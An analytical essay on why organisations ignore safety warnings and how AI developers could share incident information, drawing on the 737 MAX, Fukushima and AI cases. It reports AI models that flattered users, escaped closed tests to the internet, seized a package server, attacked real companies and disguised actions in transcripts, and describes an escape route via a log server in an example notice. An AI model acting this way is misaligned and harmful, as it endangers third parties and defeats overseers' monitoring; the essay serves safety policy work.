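A regulator can also have a warning and fail to act on it. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down. On November 7 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued pilots a directive on how to handle such a dive, but the directive didn't mention MCAS (Aerospace America, 2019).

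In a statistical estimate finished on December 3, the FAA predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix MCAS, according to the House Transportation Committee, which investigated the crashes. The planes kept flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between October and the following March. On March 10, 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

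The estimate of 15 crashes was less alarming for the decision the FAA faced than it sounds, because it covered 4,800 planes over 30 years. Fewer than 400 were in service by March, and the FAA expected a fix by July. If the risk was proportional to the number of planes flying, the estimate implied about a 2% chance of another crash before the fix, which may well still be too high for an airliner.

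The FAA's worse mistake may have been to trust the estimate, which assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly if MCAS malfunctioned. Years earlier, a Boeing test pilot had responded too slowly in a simulator, and the House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. An independent review also criticised the FAA's method for relying on subjective judgements where it lacked data, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. Better information might therefore have led the FAA to ground the planes.

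The FAA also used the estimate to support a decision it had already made. It said the analysis helped validate its November directive, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). An estimate that can only confirm an earlier choice has no value in the sense used here.

### Two warnings at OpenAI

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

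Before OpenAI launched the update, some of its expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the model scored well on the standard tests and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company considered holding the update back but launched it because of the users' response, a decision it calls "the wrong call". OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

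The users' response should have carried little weight on this point, because people tend to like flattery and would probably have liked a sycophantic model at least as much as a sound one. But the testers' warning was vague and didn't specifically identify sycophancy. It's also unclear how often testers had made similar remarks about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it didn't treat problems with a model's general behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. In May 2025 it said it was adding such tests and would consider blocking launches over behaviour problems.

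The warnings before the Hugging Face breach in 2026 were much clearer. OpenAI's staff had known for weeks that models were getting online from closed tests, yet they restarted testing two days after finding that models had taken control of the package server. Doubts about relevance can't explain this, because the warnings were about OpenAI's own models on its own network. Reluctance to postpone a product can't explain it either, because a longer pause would only have delayed an internal test. OpenAI tried to close the gaps before restarting, so it acted on the information but misjudged how much it needed to do.

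People mostly investigate ignored warnings after something has gone wrong, and a heeded warning may leave nothing to investigate, so these cases can't show how often companies ignore warnings. They are more useful for showing how a company can receive a warning and still decide badly.

### How a warning fails inside an organisation

The simplest explanation is that companies save money by leaving other people exposed to risk, but this only partly fits Fukushima. The accident forced more than 300,000 people to leave their homes, but it was also a disaster for TEPCO, which would have gained enormously from a few cheap precautions. The mismatch between who pays for safety and who benefits may have mattered more inside the company. A department that proposed a safeguard had to find the money and do the work, and it would get little credit if the safeguard prevented an accident. So even a company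 that had to pay for all the harm it caused could decide as though it would pay for only a fraction.

When a company makes promises before it has test results, acting on a warning can become more expensive. In 2011 Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each 737 MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots couldn't fly it interchangeably with the previous model. The House Transportation Committee calculated that this could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million if the FAA had required simulator training. In 2013 Boeing staff noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to stricter certification and more training. In 2014 Boeing announced that experienced 737 pilots wouldn't need simulator training, although the FAA had yet to decide. The programme's two most senior managers said they knew little about the Southwest contract, so its influence is uncertain.

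An AI developer sets itself a deadline when it announces a launch before it has finished testing. Rapid progress could also create deadlines. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, worries that companies will run out of time to prepare safeguards and will break their safety policies, "at least in spirit".

Companies also find reasons to think their own systems are different. After a plant in Taiwan lost all power in 2001, TEPCO concluded that this was very unlikely to happen at its own plants because it inspected and maintained them properly. In February 2019, FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off". Such beliefs are sometimes right, and a developer should discount a warning about a very different model. But they are also convenient, which can sway a decision even when the convenience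 is small.

Suppose the developer in the release example bears 40% of the harm. After a strong warning, its own expected loss from releasing would be about 11.9, so it should add the safeguard. But if it persuades itself there's an even chance the warning is noise, its estimate of that loss falls to about 6.9, and it releases the model. If it bore all of the harm, the same doubt would not change its decision.

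Sometimes nobody has the job of acting. At Davis-Besse, the warning never reached the operators who needed it. At TEPCO, several departments received the warning, but none took charge. The civil engineers who estimated tsunami heights had no training in reactor accidents, and the staff who designed the plant's equipment waited for them to settle on a height. At the FAA, the estimate went to a review board in Seattle, and the House Transportation Committee couldn't find out which senior leaders had seen it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI adopted a rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. This deals with the problem by making a pause the default.

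A large number of low-value reports can hide the important ones, because reading reports takes time. Suppose a safety team can investigate 20 reports a month and receives 20, of which five are serious. It will find all five. If it receives another 180 unimportant reports a month that look much the same, it will find one serious report every two months on average. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reporting schemes can be "too broad to be actionable", but this is a concern about how schemes might work, not evidence that AI developers receive too many reports.

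A company may overlook an important report because it ranks reports by the wrong measure. When the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami flooded seawater pumps at a nuclear plant in Madras, the event was rated 0, the lowest level on the international severity scale. TEPCO, which operated the Fukushima plant, says it paid the event little attention because of that rating. The rating reflected how little damage the flood had done, but TEPCO needed to know how much damage a similar flood could do at Fukushima. An AI developer that ranks reports by actual harm would likewise pay too little attention to near misses.

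### When a company manages the evidence

The failures described so far can happen even when people want to know the truth, but a company may not want to know it. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall (2025) draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to identify four ways an AI developer could obstruct the use of risk information. It could influence which research gets done and how, control who sees the results, affect how much people trust them, or avoid acknowledging a risk.

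These practices could stop information from improving a decision at almost every step. A developer might not run a test, or might keep the result within one team so that it never reaches the people who decide on a release. It could also demand near-certainty from studies that find a danger while accepting weak studies that find none. The practices could mislead the company's own leaders as well as outsiders, so a developer that hid a problem from the public might make worse decisions itself.

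The historical parallels show that companies can behave this way, but not how often AI developers do. None of the OpenAI cases is a clear example. The GPT-4o testers' doubts reached the people who made the decision, and OpenAI then published an embarrassing account of what had happened. But it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company overlooked a test or preferred not to run it.

### Can disclosure change the incentives?

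The argument so far assumes that a developer's incentives are fixed. Disclosure could change them if the information also reaches people who can penalise the developer for a careless decision. Customers could leave, and insurers could charge more. Directors could ask why the company released a model despite a warning, and a court could treat the warning as proof that the harm was foreseeable. Kolt and colleagues hope that reporting would also strengthen safety culture across the industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that better documentation of risk management could reduce developers' costs as well as make AI safer. If better documentation reduced the cost of the example's safeguard to less than 5.9, the developer would use the safeguard after a warning even without outside pressure.

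The pressure wouldn't need to be very strong either. Suppose the developer still bears a fifth of the harm, but pays an extra 10 if it causes harm after ignoring a warning. Its expected loss from releasing after a warning rises from 5.9 to 8.9, so it adds the safeguard. However, the penalty also gives it a reason not to want the warning:

| | Bears a fifth of the harm | Bears a fifth, plus 10 if it ignored a warning | Bears three-tenths, warned or not |
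|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's expected loss from release after a warning | 5.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Choice after a warning | Release as it is | Add the safeguard | Add the safeguard |
| Value of the warning system to the developer | 0 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Expected loss to everyone with the warning system | 5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

With the penalty, the developer is worse off receiving warnings, because without them it could release every model and never pay the extra 10. Good's theorem doesn't apply, since receiving the information changes how much the developer loses from a bad outcome. The penalty works as intended if the developer can't avoid the warnings. If it can, making the developer bear a larger share of the harm regardless of what it knew would be safer.

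TEPCO staff believed that if they announced a newly discovered risk, regulators and local residents would demand excessive precautions and perhaps long shutdowns. The electricity industry's federation, which included TEPCO, opposed making protections against severe accidents compulsory, partly because this might hurt the industry in a lawsuit over another company's plant. Courts and public opinion led these companies to say less about risks and, in TEPCO's case, to look for them less closely. The same could happen at an AI developer whose lawyers expect every internal warning to appear in court.

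Sharing a warning also adds little pressure if the body that receives it has the same reasons to ignore it. Japan's nuclear regulator heard at the 2006 session about the danger from a 14-metre tsunami but didn't make TEPCO prepare for one. Star Tribune's *Key findings* (2012) summarises an official inquiry that blamed the lax precautions on collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO.

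The GPT-4o case is better evidence that outside pressure can work. OpenAI reversed the update within days, partly because of feedback from users. But these users could see the fault for themselves and could stop using the product. A potential victim of a cyberattack usually isn't a customer of the developer and can't see which safeguards it has left out. The rollback is therefore weaker evidence that outside pressure would work for the risks that concern Kolt and colleagues most.

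Publicity about developers' testing has had weaker effects. Transformer reports that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Both companies had promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, though some people dispute whether the promise set a deadline. Google's seven weeks of silence about its breaches in 2026 suggests that a company can withstand a lot of pressure when nobody outside can confirm what it knows. For insurers, the closest parallel is still the US nuclear industry, where the effect of premiums can't be separated from everything else INPO did.

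Outside information might help most by giving staff a stronger argument. The GPT-4o testers had only an impression to set against favourable numbers. If an outside evaluator had measured the model's sycophancy, the testers would have had a measurement to cite, and the decision might have gone the other way. At TEPCO, the employee coordinating the tsunami work worried in 2010 that waiting for the civil engineers' review would further delay protection, and the company set up a working group in response. The group began its studies about seven months before the tsunami, which was too late.

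## How must information be passed on for another developer to use it?

A developer may be unable to act on a warning that lacks detail. OpenAI's first announcement about the Hugging Face breach was useful to Anthropic because it revealed where the attack had begun. If OpenAI had said only that a model had behaved dangerously, Anthropic would have had little to look for.

That announcement was public, but the largest developers have also had a private channel since 2025.

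### The Frontier Model Forum's channel

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. One of its original tasks was to set up secure ways to share information about risks. It began with briefings that alerted researchers at the other companies to what members had already published, such as jailbreaks that Anthropic had found. Meanwhile, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent a year working out with members' experts and lawyers what else they could share.

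The agreement that members signed in March 2025 is voluntary and covers only information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The forum kept the scope narrow so that it could bring together the teams that work on a particular risk and give them information they could act on.

All nine permitted uses concern safety or security. For example, a member can use a rival's report of a jailbreak to create training data that makes its own model more resistant, but not to make the model more capable. This restriction partly addresses the worry that information about rivals encourages racing. But a company that learns what a rival's unreleased model can do will still know it when planning its own releases, and it would be hard to prove that the information had influenced the schedule.

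The forum says its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential, protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It doesn't say in its updates who inside each company can see the material, or whether members know which of them supplied it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that in the first year members shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A collection of jailbreaks is especially easy to use because the recipient can try each one on its own model, rather than trusting the sender's results or guessing whether they apply. The forum has also used the shared information to develop guidance and test questions for requests in biology or cybersecurity that could have both legitimate and harmful uses.

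In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum claimed that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". This is plausible, since a developer can often fix a jailbreak once it knows about it. But the forum's updates up to then don't include the number of reports members had shared, any decision that changed or an independent assessment. The forum could publish the number of reports, the share that led to a change and how long this typically took, all without revealing secrets.

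The agreement's categories also don't fit the test breaches of 2026 well. A jailbreak exploits a weakness in a model, but the fault in Irregular's tests was in the machines around the models. Members could perhaps have reported the breaches as evidence of a capability of concern, because the forum's examples of such capabilities include acting autonomously. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all members, so they had a private way to warn each other, but none appears to have said whether it used it. Irregular isn't a member, although it could have fixed the fault for everyone.

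The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary sharing suits near misses and minor incidents better than formal reporting to a government does. In its slides for a government workshop that month, the forum noted that it plays no part in compulsory incident reporting. It planned to try sharing with developers outside the forum and to explore sharing with governments.

### Have developers kept their promises to share?

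In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. One commitment was to work towards sharing information about risks with governments and each other. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria, four of them about sharing, and looked for public evidence that each company had met them (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025).

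| Criterion | Companies that met it, out of 16 | Evidence that counted |
|---|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 9 (56.3%) | Sharing that goes beyond what the company publishes |
| Shares information with governments | 2 (12.5%) | OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing | 16 (100%) | Membership of the institute's consortium |
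| Belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 (43.8%) | Mostly membership of the Frontier Model Forum |

OpenAI and Anthropic met all four criteria. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft met all except sharing with governments. The 16 companies averaged 53%.

These scores mostly show whether a company had a channel, not whether anything useful went through it. The evidence stops at the end of 2024, three months before the forum's agreement. A company could score well by joining a forum and contributing nothing, but would have scored zero if it shared a lot privately and never mentioned it. Meta claimed to have met the commitment by publishing information about its models, but Wang and colleagues disagreed because everyone can already read what a company publishes.

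Companies promise less about sharing in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

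Scores for openness about test results varied more, from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest because it committed to giving summaries to the public, the government, its staff and its board. OpenAI and Microsoft scored 64%, and Google DeepMind scored 43%, partly for "aiming" to tell governments about certain serious dangers. Companies earned most of this credit for informing people other than rival developers. Microsoft was an exception because it seemed to share substantial detail about its safeguards with the Frontier Model Forum.

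Stelling and colleagues gave most of the companies' frameworks scores close to zero on plans for identifying previously unknown risks. Outside information could help these companies a lot, but a company with no process for handling a new kind of risk may not know what to do with a rival's report of one. The study assessed what companies had promised in writing, which may differ from what they do, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework.

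People who work on AI security think sharing information matters. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, then refined the results at a workshop. Participants ranked better sharing of information and incidents second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI systems, but sixth for cost-effectiveness. They ranked incident response plans third for cost-effectiveness, so they apparently expected better value from planning responses than from sharing information.

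This ranking records expert opinion and doesn't measure what sharing achieves. The paper also has an unusual conflict of interest, because three of its authors work for Irregular, whose researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses this and gives examples of recommendations that could bring Irregular business, such as standards for testing and auditing. Information sharing isn't among those examples, so this ranking may be less affected than some of the others.

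### Who should learn what

A more detailed report is more useful to another developer, but it also reveals more to a competitor. To address this, Kolt and colleagues propose differential disclosure, which means giving different recipients different information. Governments would see how a developer built its models and what it plans to train next. Other developers and independent experts would see only information about risks, harms and safeguards. An incident report, for instance, would describe the dangerous behaviour but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, and the computing power and data behind it.

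This protects trade secrets but sometimes leaves out the cause. For example, a rival might learn of an attack like the one on Hugging Face without learning that reward hacking may have contributed to it. The developer could mention the possible role of reward hacking without handing over its training data, but it would have to treat that detail as information about a risk rather than a trade secret.

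Kolt and colleagues accept that it is hard in practice to separate information that should go only to governments from information that should also go to other developers. In their cybersecurity examples, a list of known weaknesses in the software a developer uses would go only to governments. A description of an incident in which a model found a new weakness in software would also go to other developers. OpenAI's models escaped through a new weakness in software that OpenAI used, so both rules could apply.

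A detailed notice can also be dangerous. If it explains how to exploit a flaw that nobody has fixed, anyone who obtains it can exploit the flaw. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each had an independent 2% chance of leaking the notice, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11% with six recipients and 64% with 50.

Companies may want to send notices anonymously to protect their reputations. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing the developer's name from some reports to other companies but letting trusted government bodies see it. They warn that recipients might still identify the developer from the tests it ran, which seems quite likely because there are so few leading companies.

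Anonymity also makes it harder for recipients to judge whether a warning applies to them, and in the earlier release example, enough doubt made a warning worthless. To help recipients compare its situation with their own, an anonymous sender can share facts they need more than its name, such as which supplier built the test and what kind of sandbox it used.

### When to send it, and to whom

An early notice is more likely to be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will send unreliable reports if a reporting deadline is set as though the investigation were already finished. Anthropic, for example, later withdrew part of the explanation in its July account of its breaches.

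But waiting for a full report can be worse. OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after its first announcement. Suppose another developer's tests had the same fault, with an invented 1% chance of causing a breach each day. If that developer had heard nothing until the full report, the chance of a breach during those 36 days would have been about 30%. An early notice might have led it to spend a few days on unnecessary checking.

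The sender can get most of the benefit of both a fast report and a careful explanation by immediately reporting what happened and explaining why later. This works only if any correction reaches everyone who acted on the first notice. Otherwise, a recipient that built a safeguard around the original explanation might keep it for years and never build the one it needed.

If every notice went to everyone, recipients could miss the important ones. The forum deals with this by limiting the subjects that members share, which keeps the volume down but can leave a new kind of failure without an obvious category. An alternative would be to accept a wide range of reports and have someone sort them before they go out, as the nuclear industry's analysts at INPO do. That would require paid staff whom all the companies trust with reports of their failures.

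Kolt and colleagues would also limit information to developers that contribute some themselves, a principle they call reciprocity. This gives companies a reason to join. To support this, they suggest that developers could pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith.

Reciprocity would probably work well for information that saves a company effort, such as a collection of jailbreaks. It makes less sense for urgent warnings, because excluded companies can still cause harm. In the race models described earlier, news of an accident might do the most good at a company that is trying to catch up, which may have little to offer in return. A strict rule could also encourage members to send trivial reports just to qualify. It might be better to send urgent warnings to shared suppliers and every developer that could have the same fault, and to keep the more detailed follow-up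 for contributors.

### What a useful notice contains

To see how these choices work out in practice, imagine that a developer finds that a model has got onto the internet during a hacking test. The test machines had no direct connection, but they sent their logs to a server that did. The model discovered that this server would pass on any web request, and used it to break into a real company. The developer hasn't finished investigating, but it can already send other developers this notice:

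| Field | What the notice says | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary that failed | The log server passed web requests from closed test machines to the internet | Check whether its own log server does the same |
| Immediate fix | Block all outgoing connections from the log server except to the results page | Close the gap before investigating |
| Test setup | Hacking test with filters off; a named supplier built the environment; the model had been told it was offline | Compare the setup with its own tests and call the supplier |
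| How to search | In network records since March 1, look for requests from the log server to any address except the results page | Find out whether one of its own models has used the same route |
| Findings so far | Two breaches in 4,000 randomly chosen runs, out of 60,000 | Estimate how many breaches it should expect if it has the same fault |
| What is uncertain | Whether the model knew its target was real; whether older models did the same | Avoid ruling out its own older models |
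| Contact | An engineer who can answer questions today | Ask about anything that doesn't match its own system |

Suppose a second developer with records of 50,000 test runs receives this in the morning. It can block the connections within minutes and then start the search. If the search flags one run in a thousand, staff have 50 runs to read, which would take one person about four hours at five minutes each.

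A vaguer notice would mean much more work. When Anthropic searched its transcripts for any sign of internet access, it flagged about 2% of them. At that rate the second developer would have 1,000 runs to read, which would take more than 80 hours. A small company might put this off or give up.

The notice makes the first day's work manageable, but the narrow search finds only models that escaped by the same route. The second developer should therefore run a broader search afterwards, especially if it finds that its log server had the fault.

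The notice recommends network records because models can disguise their actions in transcripts, as the investigators of the Hugging Face breach found. A developer that hasn't kept such records would also learn this on the first day. It would have to search the transcripts instead, and would have less confidence in a search that found nothing.

The number of runs is easy to leave out, but it helps the recipient interpret its own results. Two breaches in 4,000 runs is one in 2,000, so a developer with the same fault and similar models would expect about 25 breaches in 50,000 runs. If it finds none, it probably doesn't have the same problem. This only works if the sender chose its 4,000 runs at random. If it started with the most suspicious ones, the true rate would be lower and finding no breaches would be less reassuring.

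### What can wait and what can stay private

The sender doesn't need to explain on the first day why the model attacked a real company, whether its training contributed, or whether other models would do the same. These questions matter for later decisions, such as whether to change the training of the next model, but other developers can close the gap before they are answered. The sender could promise an update within a week or two and a fuller report after that. It should eventually report whether its fix worked, because other developers may have copied the fix.

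Some information can stay private permanently. Recipients don't need the model's size or architecture, the names of the staff involved, or the model's scores on unrelated tests. They also don't need the exact commands the model used, as long as they know which boundary failed. If the flaw is in a supplier's product, the supplier does need the commands to fix the flaw before anyone else learns how to exploit it.

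The victim's name can usually stay private as well, but not if an exercise's fictional target has the same name, as happened in one of Anthropic's breaches. Any developer that used the same exercise would need the name to search its own records and to keep its models from attacking that company again.

It's harder to decide how much to reveal about the model's abilities. If only an exceptionally capable model could have found the route through the log server, a developer with weaker models has more time to respond. But disclosing this would also reveal to competitors that the sender has such a model. A rough description might be enough, such as whether models already on the market could have done the same thing. If the sender doesn't know, recipients should assume that those models could.

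### The standards body that three developers are planning

A common format for notices would save time in an emergency, and an industry standards body could provide one. OpenAI said on September 15, 2026 that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The body doesn't appear to have launched yet.

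Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes it as modelled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. Most of these details come from unnamed sources, so the plan may differ from the reports or have changed since.

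It's not clear that this body would share any information between developers. A standard for reporting incidents could require a company to tell the body, the public or its competitors. If reports went only to the body, other developers would benefit only if its staff passed on the lessons, as INPO's do. According to Stan, the body's enforcement powers are also unsettled. If it certifies auditors, it could ask them to check whether each developer had followed up on the notices it received, much as INPO's visiting teams check nuclear plants.

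The founders also haven't settled who would take part. The first round of assessments isn't expected to cover Meta or many developers of open models, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account by 李 of The Information's report, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so if the new body took over the forum's sharing, fewer of the companies with known test breaches might take part.

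Another agreement includes some companies outside the forum. In November 2026, ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, joined six governments in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies promised to give early warnings and to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and risks. Google and Meta hadn't signed. It's unclear how anyone would enforce the promises, or whether the early warnings would go directly to other developers. If they went only to governments, a developer whose model had the same fault would have to wait for an official to recognise that the warning was relevant and pass it on.

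## What keeps useful information from being shared?

In early summer 2026, OpenAI doesn't seem to have warned other developers that models were getting onto the internet from closed tests, although a short notice would have taken little work. Developers have several reasons to keep such information to themselves. People have proposed a remedy for each, but most have drawbacks.

### The sender pays and its rivals benefit

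A developer that reports a failure has to investigate it, get lawyers to approve the wording and put up with some embarrassment, while most of the benefit goes to its competitors. As an example with invented numbers, suppose six developers each have one failure a year worth reporting, and that with each report the sender loses 10 points and each of the other five gains 4. If all six report, each loses 10 and gains 20, so each ends up 10 ahead. But a developer that stays silent while the others report ends up 20 ahead. Each developer does better by staying silent whatever the others do, so nobody reports and all six are worse off than if they had all reported.

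*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003), an economic study, found that firms that share information can spend less on cybersecurity and still be better protected. However, each firm would rather use the others' information than supply its own, so firms share too little unless they have an incentive to share.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) were more optimistic in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, firms compete for customers who value security, and sharing security information and spending on security reinforce each other. Large firms gain more from sharing, as do firms in industries where products are close substitutes, and both conditions fit frontier AI fairly well. But an AI developer's customers can rarely see how secure its tests are, so they are unlikely to reward it for improving them.

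Kolt and colleagues suggest a deposit that a company would lose if it withheld a report. In the example, a deposit of more than 10 would lead the company to send the report if it were certain to be found out. But outsiders usually don't know what a company has withheld. If they would find out only one time in four, the deposit would have to be more than 40.

Outsiders know little about the sharing that does happen. Eight months after the companies signed the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) described the agreement's use as unclear. Evaluators working inside a developer could check whether the developer had reported what it knew, if their contracts allowed this.

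### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A government could require developers to disclose the results of their safety tests, but a developer could then avoid having bad results to disclose by not running the tests. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) found that a duty to disclose makes the best use of what firms already know, but that firms investigate more when they can keep bad news to themselves. The duty can discourage so much investigation that the public is better off without it.

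In the earlier release example, a model has a 5% chance of a flaw that causes a loss of 100, of which the developer bears only a fifth, and a safeguard costs 8. The developer can now also run a test that costs 0.3 and always finds the flaw if there is one. If it has to publish a bad result, it loses a further 10 because customers move to its rivals.

If the developer releases the model without testing it, its expected loss is 5% of 20, or 1. If it tests privately and adds the safeguard when necessary, its expected loss is 0.3 plus 5% of 8, or 0.7, so it tests. If it must publish the result, the expected loss from testing rises to 0.3 plus 5% of 18, or 1.2, so it doesn't test.

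| Rule | Does the developer test? | Its expected loss | Expected loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duties | Yes | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Must publish any test results | No | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Must test and publish the results | Yes | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The last column leaves out the lost customers because rivals gain them. In this example, a duty to disclose makes things much worse, but adding a duty to test undoes the harm. Under the third rule, unlike the first, other developers also learn about the flaw, a benefit the table doesn't count.

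A developer that bore all the harm would test under any of these rules, because it would lose 5 by releasing an untested model. Polinsky and Shavell similarly find that if a firm must pay for all the harm its product causes, whether or not it was careless, making disclosure compulsory makes no difference.

Shavell had been more favourable to disclosure duties in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994). A seller who must reveal what it learns may still want to investigate, because buyers will pay more for a product when they know how best to use it. This incentive works when the buyers themselves benefit from the information. But the potential victims of an AI model that breaks into other companies' systems mostly aren't its developer's customers, so they wouldn't pay the developer to test it.

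A developer that is required to test its models may choose an easy test. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, doesn't deal with this. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the bill sets no particular standard and requires developers only to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025). A company can therefore report less by assessing less. A law could instead let an outside evaluator choose the tests.

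Nobody seems to have measured how much disclosure discourages AI developers from testing. Anthropic kept searching its records after its first results embarrassed it, and then disclosed a fourth breach, so fear of bad news doesn't always stop a company from looking for it and sharing it. But Anthropic was already under close scrutiny, and a company that nobody suspects might behave differently.

### Safe harbours and the risk of protecting negligence

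A report can also become evidence against the company that wrote it. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, California's attorney general announced an investigation, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The outside researchers OpenAI invited in had agreed not to examine how well the company investigated and fixed the problem. Those questions would matter a great deal in a negligence case, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to exclude them.

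The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects those who report in good faith from some penalties or liability. Kolt and colleagues propose one for liability from taking part in their reporting scheme. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a company may share less in a voluntary forum if what it shares could trigger a formal duty to report to the government. A law could prevent this by keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting.

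Whether a safe harbour encourages carelessness depends mainly on what it protects. A broad one might reduce the damages a company pays if it promptly reports an accident. In the release example, a developer that is liable for all the harm faces an expected loss of 29.6 after a strong warning, so it adds the safeguard, which costs 8. If prompt reporting removed three-quarters of its liability, its expected loss would fall to 7.4, less than the cost of the safeguard. It would then release the model without the safeguard and have more accidents, although it would report them promptly.

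A narrower rule would stop courts from using the report itself as evidence, but let victims sue on the basis of logs, emails or testimony. The company would still expect to pay for the harm, so it would have the same reason as before to prevent it. However, this rule can be unfair to victims, who might have no way to prove what happened without the developer's account. Two companies that Claude broke into hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them. A law could avoid some of this unfairness by protecting only what developers tell each other and separately requiring them to inform their victims.

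An AI safe harbour could exclude cases where staff had ignored a serious alert, much as aviation's reporting system excludes accidents and crimes. But those are often the cases other developers most need to hear about, and a company that feared its own case was excluded would have a reason not to report it. Any rule therefore has to give up some protection for candid reports or some punishment for the negligence they reveal.

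### When the details are dangerous

The risk of helping attackers is a better reason to withhold information. Software companies handle this risk with delayed disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the supplier privately and publishes after a fixed period. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives suppliers 90 days, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The deadline stops suppliers from using secrecy to delay a repair indefinitely.

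Restricted disclosure limits who gets the information rather than when they get it. OpenAI sensibly told JFrog in private about the flaw in JFrog's server software. But other developers could have used the much less dangerous information that models in closed tests were getting online through the servers that supplied their software. Anyone with a similar server could have checked it without knowing how to exploit the flaw, so the danger was a reason to withhold only the method of attack.

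Delay works less well for some AI risks because it is meant for dangers that end once the supplier issues a repair and customers install it. A developer may have to retrain a model to repair a weakness that came from its training, and it can't repair copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. If a model reveals a new route to a biological weapon, a description of that route will be just as dangerous in 90 days. Developers would have to restrict such information permanently, perhaps sharing it only with specialists who could write a test for the ability without revealing the route.

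Restricting who can read a report gives a company a respectable excuse for hiding an embarrassing failure. A government body or an evaluator could read the full report and decide what other developers may see, but it would need enough expertise to do this quickly.

### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so companies need to be careful when they share safety information. The risk depends mostly on what they discuss. Sharing a collection of jailbreaks is less risky than agreeing to postpone new models, because only the delay limits what customers can buy.

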